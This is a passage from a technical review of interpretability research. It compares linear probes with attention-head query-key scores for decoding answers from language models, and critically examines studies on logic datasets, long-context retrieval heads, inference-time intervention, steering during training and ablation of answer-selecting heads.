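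A probe has a constant $b$ that sets its cut-off, while the head's cut-off is always zero. If a head's value is 0.9 for every true statement and 0.2 for every false one, it separates the two perfectly, but its cut-off of zero classifies every statement as true. A probe would learn to subtract 0.5. Choosing a head by its accuracy therefore favours one for which zero is a good cut-off on the calibration questions.

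#### Results on the calibration dataset

For each type of problem, Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head on 600 questions, half of them true, and tested it on several thousand others. They included equal numbers of statements with and without "not", so that a head couldn't succeed by detecting negation. The simplest problems use only one rule, modus ponens: if every impus is a shumpus and Polly is an impus, then Polly is a shumpus. Others combine six rules. These are the accuracies in percent for arguments of one and five steps:

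| Model | Method | One rule, 1 step | One rule, 5 steps | Six rules, 1 step | Six rules, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | output | 59.4 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| | score | 89.1 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | output | 98.4 | 87.8 | 68.5 | 57.3 |
| | score | 98.8 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | output | 98.7 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| | score | 98.2 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 70.7 |
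| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | output | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 82.5 |
| | score | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 86.3 |

The base Llama model has the largest gap in the table, 29.7 points on one-step arguments, but its output was more accurate on five-step arguments than on one-step ones. A model that can't follow one step shouldn't be able to follow five, so its low accuracy on the short arguments probably comes from something other than logic, such as a misplaced cut-off. This gap almost disappears in the instruction-tuned version. The gaps on arguments with six rules are better evidence, because they persist after instruction tuning and the output becomes less accurate as the arguments get longer, but the study doesn't test whether a different cut-off for the output would close them.

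The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B are less reliable. Its ten figures for prompts with one to five irrelevant premises are identical to those for arguments of one to five steps, almost certainly because of a copying error in one of the two tables.

#### Transfer to other datasets

To test whether the heads respond to logic in general, Tulchinskii and colleagues took five heads per model that had done well on PrOntoQA-OOD and used them on two other datasets. PARARULE Plus has short descriptions of people and rules such as "strong people are smart", again with the answers "true" and "false". Extended-Multi-LogiEval has everyday situations and the answers "yes" and "no". If people who use a fishing rod catch fish and Michael uses one, does he catch fish? The table gives the accuracy in percent of the more informative heads, with columns for the number of steps:

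| Model and head (layer, head) | PARARULE, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | LogiEval, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (22, 9) | 71.0 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 24.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (20, 6) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B output | 62.4 | 62.6 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B (22, 26) | 67.4 | 74.2 | 55.0 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
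| DeepSeek 7B (22, 24) | 65.2 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B (21, 12) | 49.8 | 52.0 | 44.5 | 47.4 | 76.8 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B (22, 16) | 32.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 | 23.9 | 46.9 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B output | 49.7 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

Head 9 of layer 22 in Qwen2.5 1.5B is 9 to 16 points more accurate than the model's output on PARARULE Plus, but its accuracy falls to 24.5% on the one-step questions of the other dataset. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, guessing gives 50% on average, and on 1,300 questions it would almost always land between 47% and 53%. The head therefore still separates the two kinds of question quite well but gives the wrong answer to most of them, and reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 75.5%. On two and four steps, its accuracy of 45.3% is only just below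 the range expected from guessing, so reversing its answers would help little.

Reversing a head takes only one bit of information, but that bit has to come from labels for the new dataset. Without those labels, a researcher who relied on the head would do worse than chance.

In an earlier version of the paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues suggested that transfer to this dataset might be weaker because its answer words are different. The formula for $w$ makes this plausible. With "yes" and "no", the direction becomes $W_k^\top W_q\,(x_{\text{yes}}-x_{\text{no}})$, so the same head gives a different probe, which may even point the opposite way. But the answer words can't explain the results for head 16 of layer 22 in the DeepSeek model. It did well on PrOntoQA-OOD and was wrong on about two thirds to three quarters of the PARARULE Plus questions, although both datasets use "true" and "false".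 The researchers call such heads "inverse-logic" heads. This one may respond to a property that goes with true statements in one dataset and false ones in the other, just as association with a subject usually goes with true statements but with false ones when the statements contain "not".

The best cases for transfer are heads 24 and 26 of layer 22 in the DeepSeek model. Both beat the output on both datasets at every length, though head 26 leads by less than 4 points on LogiEval. None of the five Qwen heads beats the output throughout. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried choosing DeepSeek heads on a mixture of PrOntoQA-OOD and FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. On PARARULE Plus, the five heads chosen on FOLIO average 59.5%, those chosen on the mixture 49.4%, and those chosen on PrOntoQA-OOD 49.1%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the mixture gave better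 average accuracy than either dataset alone. The mixture comes out ahead, at 61.6%, only when the answers of the two heads that are mostly wrong are reversed.

### Decodable validity and answers near chance

The closest linear-probe counterpart is the logic study by Villuri and colleagues, whose probe reached 89.8% accuracy on Qwen3 0.6B. They used different models, real words instead of invented ones, and a cut-off learned from labels. They also tested their probe on new logical structures within one dataset, not on other people's datasets. The probe's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that probes work better than heads on logic tasks.

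Other researchers have found that what a probe can decode about validity may differ from how a model behaves. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) cites a September 2026 paper on this, *When Decodability Is Not Enough* by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava. In the most striking form of this result, a probe separates valid arguments from invalid ones while the model's accuracy stays near 50%. But a misplaced cut-off is enough to keep accuracy near 50%, as with one model in the study by Villuri and colleagues, which answered YES to everything.

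The transfer table suggests that this is common. On the LogiEval questions with two, three and four steps, the output accuracies of Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely by accident, but they would if both gave the same answer almost every time. In that case, the accuracy would only reflect how many correct answers are "yes", and the heads' lead over the output would not show whether the output probabilities contain information about an argument's validity.

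Current models typically score well above chance. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models judged validity correctly in 80.6% to 90.9% of cases when they answered immediately, and all ten models tested exceeded 89% after written reasoning. When they erred, they often judged arguments with plausible conclusions valid and those with implausible conclusions invalid. The study also found that hidden states represent validity and plausibility along similar directions, so a probe trained to find one is likely to pick up some of the other. PrOntoQA-OOD has an advantage here because its conclusions use invented words, such as "numpus" and "zumpus", and so are neither plausible nor implausible.

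Invented words can also make the answer harder to decode. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on problems with made-up words for directions scored 0.68, not far above the 0.615 it reached with shuffled labels. According to the paper, such a result doesn't prove that the answer is absent from the model, because it might still be in other layers or tokens, or a non-linear probe might find it.

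### Finding the right passage in a long document

A model can fail to answer a question about a long document because it doesn't find the relevant passage or because it doesn't use what it found. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu et al., 2024) used probes to distinguish these failures, and reported that probes could locate the needed information from the model's hidden states even when the model failed to use it.

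Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, looked for the passage in attention heads instead. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, a head's score is the attention that the words of the question give to the passage:

$$R_h(q,d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q\in q}\ \sum_{t_d\in d}A_h^{t_q\to t_d}$$

Here $A_h^{t_q\to t_d}$ is the attention score from one token of the question to one token of the passage, and $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the question. This method also uses the heads' actual attention and averages over 16 heads in the smaller models, and *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* builds on it. To choose the heads, the researchers needed labels for the relevant passages but not the answers, and 70 examples were enough.

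Some passages get high attention scores whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract these scores from the original ones. If one passage scores 0.30 with the question and 0.25 with "N/A", and another scores 0.20 and 0.05, the second ranks higher after the correction, with 0.15 against 0.05. The correction has much the same purpose as PriDe's division by the prior for each letter, but it needs an extra run for every document.

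LongMemEval tests models on questions about long chat histories. With the whole history in its prompt, Llama 3.2 3B answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. The ten passages its heads ranked highest contained 86.1% of the relevant material, and when the model received only those passages, its accuracy rose to 48.6%. This looks like a clear gap between what the model represents and what it outputs, since its heads ranked highly passages that it had failed to use.

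Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the heads, however. BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, found only 67.5% of the relevant material, but giving the model its top ten passages raised accuracy to 44.9%. BM25 therefore achieved 16.8 of the 20.5 points without any access to the model. The model seems to have struggled mainly with the length of the text, and almost any sensible selection helped. On CLIPPER, where the task is to check claims about books, finding the evidence wasn't enough to improve accuracy. The top five passages from the same model's heads contained 94.6% of the evidence, but the model did slightly worse with them (24.4%) than with the full text (25.2%).

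How well the heads rank passages is a separate question, and there the results are stronger. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* gives the share of relevant passages among the top five for heads of Qwen3 4B, before and after further training. It compares them with an embedding model, which represents each text as one vector, and with a reranker, a model built to sort search results:

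| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA | DetectiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, 8B | 62.6 | 89.1 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Reranker, 4B | 66.4 | 94.2 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Heads of the original model | 71.2 | 94.8 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Reranker after training on the same data | 69.7 | 94.0 | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| Heads after training | 77.4 | 96.9 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

The researchers chose the heads using NarrativeQA, which has questions about long stories, and the heads still beat the ready-made reranker on the other three datasets. They transferred more consistently than most of the logic heads. Heads that detect relevance may transfer more easily than heads that detect validity because a passage about the right person or event tends to resemble the question in any dataset. Only the third row is evidence about what the original model represents. For the last row, training changed all of the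 model's weights, so the result also reflects what the model learned from the labels.

In this task, an attention head can rank any number of passages, in any order, but only if they are in the prompt, because passages outside it have no keys. A probe that predicts the relevant passage's position from the hidden state at the end of the prompt needs a separate direction for each position, so a probe trained on lists of ten passages can't predict an eleventh position.

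Query-key scores require the candidate answer to be in the prompt, which matters more when a question has no listed options. If the prompt asks only where Barack Obama was born, there is no key for "Honolulu" for a head's query to match. The researcher can add a list of cities, but the model may then recognise a name that it would never have recalled, and the score would measure recognition. A probe with one class for each city can be applied to the question alone, but it can predict only cities in its training data and needs enough examples of each to learn a direction. Probes that score a complete answer, like those of Gekhman and colleagues, avoid this limit, but they also need the candidate in the text.

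## Whether the model uses the information that is read

A probe can be right about every question even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, and both are 1 for a true option and −1 for a false one. The probe reads the first number, but the later layers use only the second. Setting the first number to zero would then break the probe without changing the model's output, while setting the second to zero would make the model answer incorrectly without affecting the probe's accuracy.

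Real hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use for the output being studied. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, but later layers don't have to use them. The hidden state at one token also supplies information to later tokens, so part of it may matter for a different prediction. The fourth premise, that the information is available to the process that produces the output, therefore needs a different kind of evidence from accuracy. Researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

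### Ways to intervene

One option is to remove the direction that a probe reads. If $\hat w$ is this direction, scaled to length one, then

$$h'=h-(\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

has no component along it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this idea on BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). For example, they removed information about parts of speech and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that a property which probes read very accurately isn't necessarily one the model uses for its predictions.

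In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another, as Marks and Tegmark did with the statements about Chicago and Toronto. If she copies one head's output from a prompt where the answer is "B" into a prompt where the answer is "D", and "B" becomes more probable, the head's output contains something that influences the choice. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $\hat w$ to the hidden state $h$, giving $h'=h+\lambda\hat w$. Zero-ablation sets a head's output to zero.

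Any large enough change damages a model, so each of these tests needs a comparison with random directions of the same length or with randomly chosen heads. Later parts of a network may also compensate for a change, as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, so a head that normally contributes to the answer can appear to contribute nothing.

### Inference-time intervention

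Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where and how to steer LLaMA 7B. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with 5,918 true and false answers. They joined each answer to its question and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each probe took the output of a single head as its input, rather than a whole hidden state.

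The best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out answers correctly. Always choosing "false" would get about 56%, because false answers are more common. Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 points between the accuracy of the probes and of the model's own answers, but a probe classifies an answer that someone else has written, while the model has to produce one. The researchers also seem to have split the data by answer rather than by question, so a probe's training data could have included other answers to a test question.

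They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them, and changed their outputs at every token the model generated:

$$o_h'=o_h+\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a direction associated with truth, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues looked for the best strength for each direction separately. All results are in percent:

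| Direction added | Strength $\alpha$ | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Difference of class means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |

The random direction has almost no effect, so the gains depend on which way the activations move and not just on disturbing them. The probe's direction is much less effective than the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark later found the same pattern in Llama 2. One reason may be that the probe's direction is tilted to cancel out unrelated properties, so adding that direction to an activation also changes those properties.

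The shift is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. If the model then writes more true answers, the specific facts must come from the model. This is good evidence that LLaMA can output some truths it normally doesn't. But a prompt can provide the same kind of evidence. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, worked examples in the prompt raised the main score from 30.5% to 49.5%, and the intervention raised it to 43.5%.

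The effect of shifting a head by 15 to 20 standard deviations is weaker evidence that the model uses the probed information when it answers normally. Such a shift takes the head far outside its usual range, and later layers may handle such values differently from ordinary ones.

Multiple-choice accuracy, which TruthfulQA measures by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, also rises by only 3.1 points. The intervention therefore changes what the model writes much more than which answer it ranks first, so it closes few gaps. Gains on other datasets were sometimes slightly larger. With directions and settings from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

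Park and colleagues' repair depended on the question, but it moved the hidden state only along the directions that predict the model's choice. It therefore doesn't test whether the model ever uses the directions that the probe for the correct option reads.

### Steering at different stages of training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) applies steering to models at several stages of their training. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released versions saved during training. It tests six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. For each of four kinds of task, it measures how well a probe reads the target property, how well the model's output scores separate right from wrong, and how far the output moves when Xun adds the probe's direction to the hidden state.

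The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The outputs' AUC rose much more slowly, from 0.524 to 0.909 in the largest model, where it passed 0.9 only at the last saved version. Steering had almost no effect at any stage. Xun compared each effect with those of random directions of the same length, and in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step the difference was less than two standard deviations. Four of the other five effects went in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

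About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, so five exceptions are not many. The title says that representations become readable "before they become causal", but none of the six models shows a significant effect at the end of training, so the steering results show no causal effect rather than a delayed one.

The absence of an effect in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and in the largest model is hard to interpret, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size it found elsewhere. Typical measurement noise was 0.029 for the first and 0.033 for the second. The largest effect anywhere was a change of 0.016 in the difference between the right answer's score and its strongest competitor's, before softmax.

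Xun reports that larger shifts did not help, which is evidence against the size of the shift as an explanation. But Xun's main figures come from adding a vector of length one, while the typical component along the probe's direction in the fully trained 12B model was 2.16. Li and colleagues used shifts many times larger than the normal variation and applied them to dozens of heads at once, so the two studies' findings can both be correct for the interventions they tested.

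According to Xun, the model writes the property more and more strongly into its hidden states during training, while the output depends on it less and less. The component along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times, and the effect of steering was below 0.11% of that component in the final versions of the three largest models. However, the effect of steering stayed roughly constant, so its ratio to the growing component would fall even if the output depended on the direction exactly as before.

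The 12B model's output eventually separates right from wrong quite well, so information about the answer reaches the output. It may do so through directions that the probe doesn't use. A failed attempt to steer the model along one direction is therefore evidence against that direction as a route to the output, but not evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

The tasks also limit the result because they are controlled contrasts between answer formats. A probe can read the property almost perfectly from a small model after 1,000 training steps. A property available that early is probably close to the surface of the prompt, unlike the name of a bus manufacturer. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models found smaller effects in the same direction, and the study's rules limited its verdict to "weak".

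### Removing the select-and-copy heads

The query-key score seems to have an advantage over a linear probe here, because queries and keys are part of the model's own computation, while the model may have no component that reads the probe's direction. But the score omits position encoding, so the model never uses that exact score, and later layers may not use what a head selects.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested the heads with zero-ablation. They took all the heads whose query-key scores did better than chance, set their outputs to zero and measured multiple-choice accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and repeated this five times. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy to near chance, a larger drop than removing random heads caused. They conclude that the selected heads have a causal role.

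Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of the model and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy again fell substantially, but in some cases removing random heads did about as much damage. For these models, the test can't always show whether accuracy fell because the model lost its ability to select answers or because it lost many heads. The researchers suggest that other heads, associated with in-context learning or alignment, may also take part in the decision. That would fit the results, but the claim of a causal role is well supported only for the base model.

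Even there, the test has several weaknesses. The selected heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones can be anywhere, so some of the difference may come from damaging the middle of the network. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. Zero can also be an unusual output for a head, which is why Lieberum and colleagues instead replaced outputs with ones from other prompts. Finally, a model that has lost many heads may fail at any task, so researchers would have to check that it still predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

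The test also ablates a whole group of heads, while the reported answers come from one. Most importantly, near-chance accuracy after ablation shows that the heads help the model when it answers correctly. When the model answers "D" although a head picks Madonna, the head's selection did not determine the answer. A more direct test would use only such questions, make the head attend fully to Madonna's line break, and check whether the model now answers "B". If it did, the later layers could use the head's selection, and the original signal was too weak. If it didn't, the head's selection would be no more available to the output than the first number in the example at the start of this section.

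### What the answer-letter heads match

Lieberum and colleagues traced the last steps of multiple-choice answering in more detail in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using six MMLU subjects that it handles well. Because each component adds its output to the hidden state, they could calculate how much each one directly raises the score of the right letter. Just 32 of the more than 5,000 heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one prompt into another, the model mostly gave the answer that was right for the first prompt.

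Some of these components are called *correct letter heads*. At the end of the prompt, such a head attends to the letter of the right option and raises that letter's probability. In the singer question, it would attend to the "B", not to the line break after "Madonna". Since that "B" comes before her name, the head must get the information about Madonna from its query.

Other heads, called *content gatherers*, seem to supply it. They attend from the end of the prompt to the last tokens of the right option's text, and their output at the end of the prompt helps form the queries of the correct letter heads. One content gatherer had little direct effect on the letters, but copying its output from another prompt had a large overall effect. Lieberum and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary. If it is right, select-and-copy heads have more in common with content gatherers than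 with the heads that choose the letter.

To find out what the correct letter heads match, they split each query and key into its average over many prompts and the remainder:

$$q^\top k=\bar q^\top\bar k+q_\delta^\top\bar k+\bar q^\top k_\delta+q_\delta^\top k_\delta$$

The terms with $\bar k$ are the same for all the letters, so they can't favour one. Only the last term contained useful information about which letter was right. The third term, which works like a linear probe with a fixed direction, contained none. These heads therefore don't detect a general sign of correctness, unlike the heads that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This makes sense for heads that compare letters, because the "B" in a prompt looks much the same whether B is right or wrong.

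Three dimensions were enough to describe how the queries and keys varied, without loss of performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query pointed in roughly the same direction as the key for the right letter. Replacing only these queries and keys with ones from another prompt shifted the model's answer, which is direct evidence that the match between a query and a key can influence an output.

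Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels to test whether the clusters stood for "second item in the list" or for the letter "B". With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional description recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in the model's predictions. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the heads hardly contributed. Removing the introduction or replacing the line breaks with other punctuation made no significant difference.

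The heads thus match partly on an item's place in the list and partly on its letter. Absolute position in the text can't be the main factor, because the two prompts usually had different lengths. The heads don't match on the option's meaning, which would have to enter earlier, when the content gatherers select the text.

Tulchinskii and colleagues found that, without worked examples, the letters were almost useless for the query-key score, and they cite Lieberum and colleagues as consistent with this. But Lieberum and colleagues also used no worked examples in this analysis, and their correct letter heads did attend to the letters. The models in the two studies may differ in this respect.

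Choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps, so a model can do one and fail at the other. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model is a likely example. With five worked examples, it got 26% of MMLU questions right when it had to choose a letter, and 32% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. It also did no better than chance on word-matching questions. The model has a little knowledge that it can't express as a letter but can express through the probabilities of whole answers, so its output does contain the information.

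### Whether later layers overwrite a right answer

In their introduction, Tulchinskii and colleagues write that later layers "tend to override" information from the middle of the network. If this were the usual cause of errors, most heads in some layer should favour Madonna, and most heads in later layers should favour Whitney Houston.

Their own counts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show something else. The model has 28 layers with 28 heads each. For every layer, they counted how many heads gave each of the six options the highest query-key score:

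| Position in the network | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | all 28 heads choose A | all 28 heads choose A |
| 43% of the way through | up to 25 heads choose F | up to 25 heads choose F |
| About two thirds | the right option becomes the most common choice | the choices are most evenly spread |
| 82% | 22 heads choose the right option | no option has more than about half the heads |
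| Last layer | at least 14 heads choose the right option | no option has more than about half the heads |

Just before the middle of the network, most heads favour neither the right answer nor the wrong one the model eventually gives. Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret the choice of F as a sign of uncertainty because they describe this option as "I don't know", but in the prompts they print, it is "None of the above". F is also always the last option, and some heads favour the last option regardless of its content. The counts therefore can't distinguish uncertainty from a preference for the last option.

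On wrongly answered questions, no layer has a clear majority that settles on the right option and then loses it. Tulchinskii and colleagues call this a "failure to consolidate", but in the same sentence they also say that later layers overwrite a correct selection.

Their error counts fit the weaker description. On three of the four datasets, the chosen head corrected no more than a third of the output's errors. On the remaining errors, the head had no right answer for later layers to overwrite. The output was also often right when the head was wrong. Across all four datasets, only the head was right on 1.84 questions for every one on which only the output was right. If later layers are said to destroy right answers in the first case, they should also be said to repair wrong ones in the second.

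The layer counts are still weak evidence. Tulchinskii and colleagues don't state how many questions the counts cover. If the figures for wrong answers are averages, they could hide agreement on individual questions. Suppose 22 heads agree on one wrong option in every question, but that option is A in a third of the questions, C in another third and D in the rest. No letter would average more than about half the heads. The 28 heads also aren't independent, since groups of seven share the same keys in this model. And a few heads may influence the output much more than the others, so the model as a whole may still favor an option that most heads don't.

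Agreement in the late layers may also result from the decision. By then, the hidden state at the colon may already contain the model's answer, and many queries would reflect it. If so, we would expect similar agreement on the wrong option when the model is wrong, but the counts show none.

If the counts are representative, "the model knows but does not say" is a misleading description of most of these errors, because it suggests that the model has settled on an answer that it doesn't output. Most of the errors would be closer to the singer question in Llama 2 7B, where the two most robust heads pick different singers. A researcher who calibrates well on labelled examples will often choose the better head, and its answers may be more accurate than the model's output over thousands of questions. But the model has no labelled examples to use in choosing between heads on this question. Some of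 its heads favour the right answer, but the rest of the network doesn't reliably give them more weight than the heads that favour a wrong one.
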